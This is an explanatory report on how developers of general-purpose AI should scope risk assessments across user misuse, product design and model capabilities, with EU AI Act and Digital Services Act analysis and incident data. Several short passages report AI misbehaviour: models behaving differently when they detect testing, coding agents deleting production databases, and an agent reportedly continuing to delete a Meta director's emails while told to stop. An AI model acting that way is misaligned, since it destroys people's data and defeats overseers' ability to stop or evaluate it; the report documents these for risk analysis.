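# Which harms should developers of general-purpose AI assess: user misuse, product design or model capabilities?

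## What is a risk assessment of general-purpose AI, and what are the three sources of harm?

In a risk assessment of general-purpose AI, a developer tries to identify the harms an AI model or product could cause, estimate how likely and severe they are, and judge whether they are acceptable. General-purpose AI covers models that can do many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the products companies build around them. The EU and a few other jurisdictions now require some developers to do these assessments, but their laws differ on which harms developers must assess.

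The harms of general-purpose AI have three main sources. People misuse AI products, for instance to write scams. The design of a product can harm people who use it as the company intended. And some models can do dangerous things, such as help a novice make a weapon. An assessment that looks for harm from one source may miss harm from the others.

### Model, system and service

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes general-purpose AI models from general-purpose AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can integrate it into many kinds of product. A general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and serves a variety of purposes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts,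 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

A service is what the public uses, such as a search engine, a social network, or a chatbot's website. The chatbot may be the whole service or one feature of it. The term matters in law because the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, places duties on services, while the AI Act places them on models and systems.

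Different people decide about each layer.

| Layer | Who controls it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | Training data, training targets, which requests the model learns to refuse, whether outsiders can download it |
| System | Product maker | Standing instructions, memory, tools, filters on what goes in and comes out |
| Service | Platform | Where the chatbot appears, who can reach it, default settings |
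| Use | User | What to ask for, and what to do with the answer |

One company often appears in several of these rows. OpenAI, for example, trains its models, builds ChatGPT and runs the website. In other cases different organisations fill these rows, as when a shop commissions a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The AI Act calls the developer of a model or system a "provider" and an organisation that uses a system in its own work a "deployer", and neither term covers people who use a chatbot privately. Bengio and colleagues observe that this spread of responsibility makes it hard to trace a harm to one design choice.

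Developers give users some control over a model when they publish its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily than they could on the developer's own website.

### The steps of an assessment

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying them is the simplest method, but it can give different risks the same score. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 billion both have an expected loss of €10,000, though few people would treat them alike. A risk matrix preserves the difference by recording probability and severity separately.

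The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the fullest official description of the procedure. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The procedure has four steps.

The first step is to identify the risks. The developer lists them using past incidents, information about similar models and anything that regulators have passed on, then writes scenarios describing how each risk might come about. Testers can try out a scenario in which one person with no technical skill runs fifty romance scams at once, whereas "someone commits fraud" is too vague to test.

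In the analysis, the developer gathers evidence on each risk. Some of it doesn't depend on the particular model, such as research literature, incident databases, and interviews with experts or people the product might affect. The rest comes from testing. Benchmarks test the model on fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers attack the system as an adversary would. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model, which shows what the model adds beyond a search engine and a library. From this evidence, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

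These tests have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently during tests. They also warn that the risk is not necessarily low just because a red team finds no problems.

Next the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the estimate with criteria it wrote beforehand. Under the European Commission's code, these criteria are normally tiers of model capability, and the developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. The developer also chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that writing the criteria in advance at least stops a company from shifting them just before a release. This slightly overstates the protection, because a company may revise its framework if it records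 how and why.

If the risk is too high, the developer mitigates it, for example by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting access to vetted users or keeping the model off the market. The developer then repeats the process from the identification step, since a fix can fail or create a new problem. The Code uses "assessment" for the first three steps only and treats mitigation as the response to them. A developer must complete the full process at least once before it puts a model on the market, and lighter tests and monitoring continue for as long as the model is available.

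### How misuse, design and capability combine

Misuse means using a system to cause harm, or in a way that goes against its rules or intended purpose. People can therefore misuse a system without meaning harm, as when a parent asks a homework assistant about the dose of a medicine. EU law calls such behaviour "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the developer could have predicted it. A design harm results from a choice about the product, such as a feature, a default setting or a training target, even when people use the product as intended. A capability harm is one that a model's abilities make possible, such as help with building a weapon, or damage from a model that acts without supervision.

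A hypothetical company sells a chatbot as an everyday assistant with a long-term memory, so that it can resume a conversation from months ago. The company trained it on answers that users rated highly, so that it would please them. The underlying model also programs well enough to find security flaws in other people's software.

A single harm can involve user misuse, model capabilities and product design. Suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write messages to lonely pensioners. The fraudster is misusing the chatbot, but the scheme also needs a model that writes convincingly and a product that lets the requests through. The product's memory helps too, by storing details such as each victim's grandchildren and ailments so that later messages are consistent with earlier ones. Real cases of AI-assisted fraud are well documented. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who transferred millions to impostors,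 and a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. How often such fraud happens is much less clear, because victims are often too embarrassed to report it.

Another customer talks to the chatbot every evening without breaking any rules. The chatbot agrees with him, remembers his troubles and is always available, and after some months he has stopped calling his friends. The main cause is the product's design. Bengio and colleagues review several studies which found that products optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence, although only a small share of companion app users show increased loneliness and reduced social contact. Capability also plays a part, since a less capable model would probably hold his attention less.

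Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A company's security staff can use that ability to repair their software, but attackers can also use it to break into networks. Whether anyone is harmed depends on who asks and on what the product allows, such as whether the chatbot can run code by itself, whether a filter catches suspicious requests, and whether the company checks who its customers are.

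Misuse, design and capability are causes, and most harms have more than one, so sorting each harm into a single category loses information that an assessor needs. A company that files the scams under "misuse" is likely to ban the fraudster's account and may overlook a design remedy, such as limiting what the memory stores about third parties. An assessor might also miss that the memory contributes to both the fraud and the evening customer's dependence, because the two harms would be on different lists, handled by different teams. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, similarly states that large-scale risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and that conditions of misuse and the model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools also influence them.

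A model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, are harder to assign to one source of harm. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) gives the ability to write code as an example of a capability and the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, as an example of a propensity. The invented chatbot's flattery is also a propensity. It is a property of the model, but it comes from the company's decision to train on user ratings, so it belongs with design. Tests of ability can easily miss propensities. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

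Other propensities determine whether a model uses a dangerous capability. A model that could evade human oversight is much less worrying if it has no tendency to do so. It therefore makes more sense to assess these propensities together with the capabilities. The boundary between product design and model capabilities is blurred, because every propensity results from training that developers chose, but they did not choose all the results.

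### Where the classification comes from

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided the risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step before the harm. Their example was the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

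Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third perspective, which they called structural. It covers the incentives and surroundings that lead careful people to take risks, and the ways AI changes those surroundings, for instance by making a nuclear power doubt that its missiles would survive a first strike. The brake was a design choice in the sense used above. Pressure on the engineers contributed to that choice, and similar pressure can contribute to harm from any of the three sources.

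In the current form of the division, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They add that these categories can overlap and may not cover every risk. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated facts to a loss of human control over AI. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

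Neither scheme has a separate category for design harm. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. A chatbot that keeps people talking because a company tuned it to do so has not malfunctioned by this definition. Bengio and colleagues therefore discuss dependence both in the chapter on malicious use, where they note that it can arise unintentionally, and among the systemic risks. This is a good reason to count design as a separate source of harm.

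The word "systemic" has at least three meanings in this field. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. In the AI Act it covers large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and in the Digital Services Act it covers risks from very large platforms and search engines. The risk of a biological attack planned with a model's help would therefore be systemic under the AI Act, but Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use.

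### Why scope matters

If a developer leaves a harm out of its risk assessment, the assessment won't lead it to measure or mitigate that harm. If the maker of the invented chatbot examines only dangerous capabilities, it will test how well the model finds software flaws but learn nothing about the man who has stopped calling his friends. The company may still investigate harms like his, either voluntarily or because another law requires it.

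Public benchmarks also have a limited scope. Prandi and colleagues took 194,955 questions from six of them and had a language model sort the questions by the capabilities and propensities that the EU's code lists. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to hallucinate and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. The study didn't cover the private tests that developers run for some of these abilities.

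## Where have the harms recorded so far come from?

About half of recorded AI incidents are deliberate, and fraud is the largest group among them. Harm from product design is recorded much less often. The same was true of harm from dangerous capabilities until AI-assisted cyberattacks became common. These proportions depend heavily on who collects the records. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which rely largely on press reports, and from threat reports, in which AI companies describe the misuse they have caught.

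### How incident databases code causes

*The AI risk repository* (2024), MIT's catalogue of AI risks described in other publications, classifies the cause of each risk in three ways. "Entity" records whether a human, an AI system or both make the decision or take the action that causes the risk. "Intent" records whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

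Other projects have since applied these codes to real events in the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Coders attributed 699 of the 988 incidents in the coded set (71%) mainly to an AI system and 281 (28%) mainly to a human. They classed 560 as unintentional and 416 as intentional, and placed 958 after deployment and 22 before it.

The coding rules count an AI system that generates harmful content as the cause, even though a person may have asked for it, so the 699 should not be read as capability harms. Nor should the 281 be read as misuse, because the "human" code covers poor training data and malicious design as well as improper use. Under the timing code, a chatbot trained to flatter its users would count as causing harm after deployment, even though its developer made the decisive choice months earlier. The 97% therefore does not justify skipping checks before release.

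The database's subject codes are more useful here. They put 283 incidents under malicious actors, 261 under failures and limitations of AI systems, 219 under discrimination and toxic content, 109 under misinformation, and 76 under privacy and security. About 40 fall under the two remaining subjects, socioeconomic harm and "human-computer interaction", which includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

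Of the 261 recorded failures, 253 involved a system that was not capable or reliable enough for its task, so at most eight can have involved dangerous capabilities or an AI pursuing its own goals. A similar calculation leaves six cases involving cyberattacks or weapons among the 283 incidents with malicious actors.

The coded set has no date and covers fewer than two-thirds of the entries in the database as of July 2026. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to code the same archive and covers more of it. In an earlier version of the tracker, malicious actors were involved in 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation of individuals. MIT also reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by incapable or unreliable systems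 fell. Tools that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all incidents.

The machine coding of causes seems adequate. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers coded ten incidents separately and then agreed on a joint answer for each. All eight language models tested matched the joint answers on cause at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Severity was harder to code, and the reviewers' own agreement on it was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the result is a reason to trust the tracker's figures on cause more than those on severity.

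In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the database's newest entries by theme. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with the 109 Atherton counted in the previous three months.

| Theme | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Fake citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 |
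| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual imagery and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbot conversations linked to self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Decisions by police and other institutions | 7 | 8 |
| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 |

Many of these incidents don't involve general-purpose AI. Robotaxis and facial recognition, for example, usually run on specialised systems. Atherton also warns against using the size of each group to judge how often such incidents happen. For example, the May–July batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some reports about its election and then searched the local press for older ones.

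### Misuse

*Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 study by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google, examined about 200 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the people involved needed little technical skill. They used features available to any customer, typically to impersonate someone or fabricate evidence, and usually aimed to sway opinion or make money.

The newer incident data are consistent with this for fraud and propaganda. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping is using an ordinary consumer tool, as were the X users who made sexualised images with Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot.

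Cybercrime has changed more. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account holder's actions to a standard list of attack techniques. In 560 cases (67.3%), the account holder used AI to prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered, which is harder. But the share of account holders whom Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so skill no longer made much difference to how many techniques an attacker could try.

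The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect changes in what Anthropic catches. The company found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, and analysed only those with enough detail to study.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until they didn't. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. These cases show what attackers can now do, but they are weak evidence of what most attackers do, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

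Marchal and colleagues' finding that most misuse relies on easily accessible abilities therefore still holds, but those abilities now include work that once needed a skilled hacker. This makes it harder for developers to assess misuse without also assessing capability.

Misuse doesn't always do much harm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an elaborate operation, built around a fake think tank, that apparently reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who seem not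 to have known whom they worked for. ChatGPT helped the operators, but they might have done much of this without it.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were running agent software built for security testing on cheap open models, or on commercial models through illegally resold access. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the agency said they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

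The announcement included no figures, so the size of the rise is unknown. The rise was also recent. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that three weeks before the announcement, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. A developer that relied on last summer's incident data would have underestimated this risk.

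### Product design

The 20 chatbot entries in Atherton's two roundups are the closest thing in the incident data to a count of design harms, but they include misuse. Several concern people who allegedly asked ChatGPT for help planning an attack. Others concern people who broke no rules, such as a user who set up ChatGPT as a "boyfriend", spent more than 20 hours a week with it, and described intense grief whenever it lost the context of their earlier conversations.

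OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

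These are estimates of how many people show signs of distress, not of how many ChatGPT harmed. Some people in a crisis will talk to whatever is available, and a good answer may help them. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could shift the figures considerably. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring a design harm, because the attachment is to the product itself. But lonely people may simply be more likely to grow attached.

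Experiments can separate these explanations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the amount of use was not assigned, so this is a correlation. Loneliness may have led to heavy use, or the other way round. The assigned format and type of conversation had smaller and less consistent effects. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

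Other experiments suggest that AI companions can help, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. They followed people for a week at most, which is too short to detect dependence that builds over months.

The clearest causal evidence about a specific design choice concerns how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The apps answered about four in ten with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In controlled experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. The experiments did not establish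 whether the extra messages harm anyone.

Comparing users before and after a company changes its product would give stronger evidence. OpenAI made such a change in 2025, when it released and then withdrew an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o. Usually only the company has the data to make this comparison. Lawsuits over deaths give detailed accounts of single cases, but those accounts begin as allegations.

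### Model capabilities

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues distinguished risks with documented harms from risks that were still uncertain but could be severe. They reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies had also released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. These safeguards were a precaution, and they do not show that the models could give such help or that anyone had tried to use them this way.

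The evidence on cyberattacks has become much stronger since then, as the Anthropic cases and the NCSC's announcement show. The evidence on weapons has also grown a little. Anthropic includes biological misuse and conventional weapons development among the seven areas in which it disrupted activity up to August 2026. But a disrupted operation falls far short of an attack, and neither of Atherton's roundups has a category for biological attacks.

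The records have also begun to include harm from AI agents. Atherton describes a cluster of cases from early 2026. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production infrastructure, including its database and the database's snapshots. Another wiped a live database while working on a task in a separate test environment. In a case from the later roundup, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, who was telling it to stop. These harms required both a model that could carry out long tasks and a product that let it delete things without asking, so they come from design as well as capabilities. They are small failures of control, while a lasting loss of human control over AI, which many researchers fear most, remains a projection.

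Recorded harms also tend to involve older or weaker models. In its September report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in which somebody used Claude's answers to train another model. The company attributes this to the models' strong safeguards, but some misuse may also have escaped detection. In either case, a developer about to release a more capable model can learn only a limited amount from what people did with earlier ones.

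### What the records leave out

The size of an incident database depends on how its editors define and find incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news articles. The monitor had about 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026, while the entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,618 at the end of July. The OECD observes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a rising count may reflect more reporting about AI in general.

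The press covers some kinds of harm more than others. A scam is easy to report because it has a victim, a culprit and a sum of money. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends would not make the news, and he may not connect the change with his chatbot. This alone could explain much of the gap between 20 chatbot entries in six months and the million or more people a week in OpenAI's estimates, although the product may not have harmed most of those people.

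Counts also don't measure severity. Atherton's list has one entry for an AI-generated picture that misled the authorities searching for an escaped wolf in South Korea, and one for a platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

Threat reports have a different bias. A company can detect misuse only on its own service, and it finds mainly what its filters and investigators look for, so a company that searches harder will report more misuse than a careless competitor. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no AI company sees them, and the NCSC names such models as one of the main tools in the autumn attacks. Companies also rarely report how many accounts they checked. The 832 banned accounts are therefore evidence of how known attackers use AI, but not of what share of customers are attackers.

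Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 expert review to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. Yet discrimination and toxic content make up 22% of the 988 coded incidents. Some of those incidents involve specialised systems, but a developer that relied on the review alone to list risks would miss a well-documented group of harms.

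The records give stronger grounds for including a harm in a risk assessment than for leaving one out. Fraud with ordinary tools and AI-assisted cyberattacks both happen, so an assessment that ignores either has a gap. The evidence about what causes emotional dependence is weaker, but strong enough that developers should investigate it. The number of entries is a poor basis for ranking these harms because it doesn't show how severe they are or how many cases go unreported.

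The absence of a catastrophe from the records also does not show that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI were 10% a year, which almost anyone would consider intolerable. There would still be about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of no such attack in the four years since ChatGPT came out. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but models have become far more capable in that time. For harms of this kind, developers have to rely on tests of what a model can do and on judgements about who might use it.

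## What does the EU's Digital Services Act require large services to assess?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess harm from both product design and user misuse. This duty applies to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, once the European Commission has designated them. Lawmakers adopted the DSA in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so most of the experience with it concerns feeds, adverts and online shops. That experience is still useful for AI because it shows what companies write and what regulators accept when one assessment must cover both design and misuse.

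### What Article 34 covers

Article 34 of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires a company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service in the EU. The risks can stem from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, including algorithms, or from how people use it. A company therefore can't exclude a harm because a criminal caused it or because no one broke the rules. The article doesn't define "related systems", a phrase that matters for chatbots inside larger services, such as Grok on X.

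It doesn't define "systemic risk" either. Instead it lists four categories that every assessment must include:

- the spread of illegal content, such as scam adverts or listings for unsafe toys
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
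- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

For every category except illegal content, the article covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company has to look for harms that haven't happened yet. The list is a minimum, and its categories overlap. A faked video of a candidate taking a bribe could be illegal content, an attack on the candidate's dignity and a threat to an election.

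Article 34 sets no minimum number of victims, but the services are so large that even a rare harm can affect many people. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). A feature that harmed one user in a thousand would harm 170,000 people.

Unlike the AI Act, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act doesn't mention model capabilities. A provider would have to assess a dangerous capability only if it created a risk through the service, for example if a new feature let users produce illegal content or threatened public security.

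The article also requires a company to examine whether five things influence the risks: its recommender systems and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and how it enforces them, its systems for choosing and showing adverts, and its handling of data. The company controls all five. A report that described harmful posts but ignored the feed that spreads them would therefore not meet the requirement.

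The Act explicitly requires the company to analyse how intentional manipulation of the service, including fake accounts and automated exploitation, affects the risks. The company must also consider how quickly and widely illegal or rule-breaking material can spread, and account for regional and language differences.

Suppose a gang opens 500 fake accounts on a platform and buys adverts for a bogus investment. Article 34 requires the company to assess both how the gang misuses the platform and the platform's own advertising system, which may learn who tends to click on such adverts and show those people more of them.

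The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation, when the duties start to apply. The company must then repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before it launches any function that is likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Article 34 gives no test for "critical", so the company is the first to judge whether a new feature needs its own assessment. Each assessment must be specific to the service and consider how severe and how probable the risks are. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over if regulators ask.

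### Mitigation, audits and fines

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have identified. These can include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, adding age checks, and labelling realistic generated or manipulated images, audio or video. Companies can choose among these measures, but they must consider the effects on fundamental rights. For example, a platform that deleted every post mentioning suicide would also silence people looking for help.

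Once a year, the company must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it together with the results of the risk assessment, though it may remove confidential information from the public version.

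This timetable means that the public reads about an old version of the service. The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audit reports were due around the end of August 2024. X's first assessment, published in late 2024, described the service as it stood at the end of July 2023. Regulators see the reports sooner because companies must send them as soon as they are complete.

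A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Officials have stressed that this is a maximum, not a target, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*.

### What the platforms reported

The first 19 assessments came out in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed them as a step towards transparency. But its *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many focused on risks from material that users post and failed to deal properly with the platforms' own design.

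Snap, for instance, spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly on risks from content. It didn't consider how disappearing messages, a map of friends' locations or a feature that recommended adults to minors might contribute. Meta treated well-being as relevant to several kinds of risk on Facebook and Instagram, but didn't seriously examine whether its features encourage harmful use.

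Some reports did discuss design. YouTube expressly considered whether its features could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, and X states in its *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2023* (2023) that it assessed risks from the design, functioning and use of its services. The institute wrote of "many" assessments, not all, and its examples come from only a few companies.

The criticism of the evidence is stronger. YouTube listed tools for limiting screen time but didn't report whether they reduce the risk of addiction. TikTok did the same with its daily time limit, and its auditor didn't examine whether the tool works either. The institute cites documents from American lawsuits showing that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. Liberties and EPD, two civil society organisations that reviewed the first reports, also complained that the reports lacked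 data on whether mitigation works.

The companies had some excuse because, as the institute acknowledged, the Commission had issued no formal guidance on methods. Each platform and auditor largely invented its own. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared how social media companies rated their risks in the second round of reports, from 2024. Snapchat scored severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. A "medium" risk on one platform therefore can't be compared with a "medium" on another.

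Even within one company, the ratings are hard to interpret without the evidence behind them. Before counting its safeguards, Meta placed Facebook's risk from child sexual abuse material in tier 5, from hate speech in tier 4 and from intellectual property infringement in tier 2. After counting them, it placed all three in tier 2. This implies that the safeguards greatly reduce the risk from abuse material but have no measurable effect on the risk from intellectual property infringement. Both may be true, but outsiders would need data on the safeguards to check.

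Watolla also argues that X's description of its risks in 2024 shifts responsibility from the company to its users. X wrote that "bad actors" misuse it as they misuse other social media, and that many of the harms on it are extensions of offline risks. X is surely right that the same fraudsters work across several platforms, but this doesn't explain what its own feed and advertising system add to the fraud.

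### The regulators' overview

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. The report must break the risks down by member state. The first edition appeared in 2025.

Watolla's paper largely criticises that edition. The Board organised its chapter on risks around the four categories of Article 34, in the same order, and mostly summarised what companies and civil society groups had submitted. It didn't work out which risks were most common or how they varied between countries. It listed possible safeguards without judging whether they work, and declined to call them best or even good practices. Readers also can't trace most of its claims to a source.

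These are serious gaps, since the law requires nearly all of the missing material. The Board's refusal to judge whether companies complied is easier to defend, because the Commission was already investigating several of them and a verdict from the Board could have prejudged those cases.

Another of Watolla's objections, that the Board covers only harms that have already happened, is doubtful. Watolla cites a sentence in which the Board says it gives no "overview of risks that would have materialised", but the more natural reading is as a warning that the risks it lists may not have led to harm.

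### Final decisions against Temu and AliExpress

The Commission's cases show more clearly than the reports what an adequate assessment has to contain, though the cases are at different stages. In a preliminary finding, the Commission explains why it believes a company broke the law, and the company can inspect the file and reply. A non-compliance decision ends that stage and can include a fine, but the company can still challenge it in court.

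| Company | Subject | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | Assessment of illegal products | 28 May 2026 | Final decision, €200 million fine |
| AliExpress | Assessment and mitigation of illegal products | 20 July 2026 | Final decision, €550 million fine |
| TikTok | Addictive features | 6 February 2026 | Preliminary finding |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the feed | 6 November 2026 | Preliminary finding |
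| Meta | Scam adverts | 3 December 2026 | Preliminary finding |

The European Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, solely for failings in its 2024 risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers come across illegal products. It also failed to properly assess how its recommender system, or its scheme for paying influencers to promote goods, could spread those products further.

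To check the second point, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had small parts that a child could choke on. The results show that Temu could have found the problem by testing its own goods. They don't measure what share of everything on Temu is unsafe, because the testers picked particular kinds of product.

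Temu called the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted by the news site Moedani, the company objected that the decision concerned its first assessment under the DSA and didn't reflect its current systems. This is some argument for a smaller fine, given how little guidance companies had in 2024, but a weaker defence of the assessment itself. Article 34 explicitly requires an assessment specific to the service, so Temu didn't need guidance to know that sector-wide figures would not be enough.

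The AliExpress fine, the largest so far under the DSA, covers mitigation as well as assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the marketplace failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products or to take effective measures against it. Retail Insight Network's *EU fines AliExpress €550m* lists some of the weaknesses. AliExpress punished dishonest sellers inconsistently, and sellers could avoid stricter checks by putting a product in the wrong category. The team that checked whether sellers had permission to use a brand was too small, and sellers could get around its checks.

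The Commission treated the breach as particularly serious but gave AliExpress some credit because the law was new (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026). AliExpress told the Associated Press that the fine was disproportionate and did not account for improvements it had made (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026). The company plans to appeal (Oelofse, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*, 2026).

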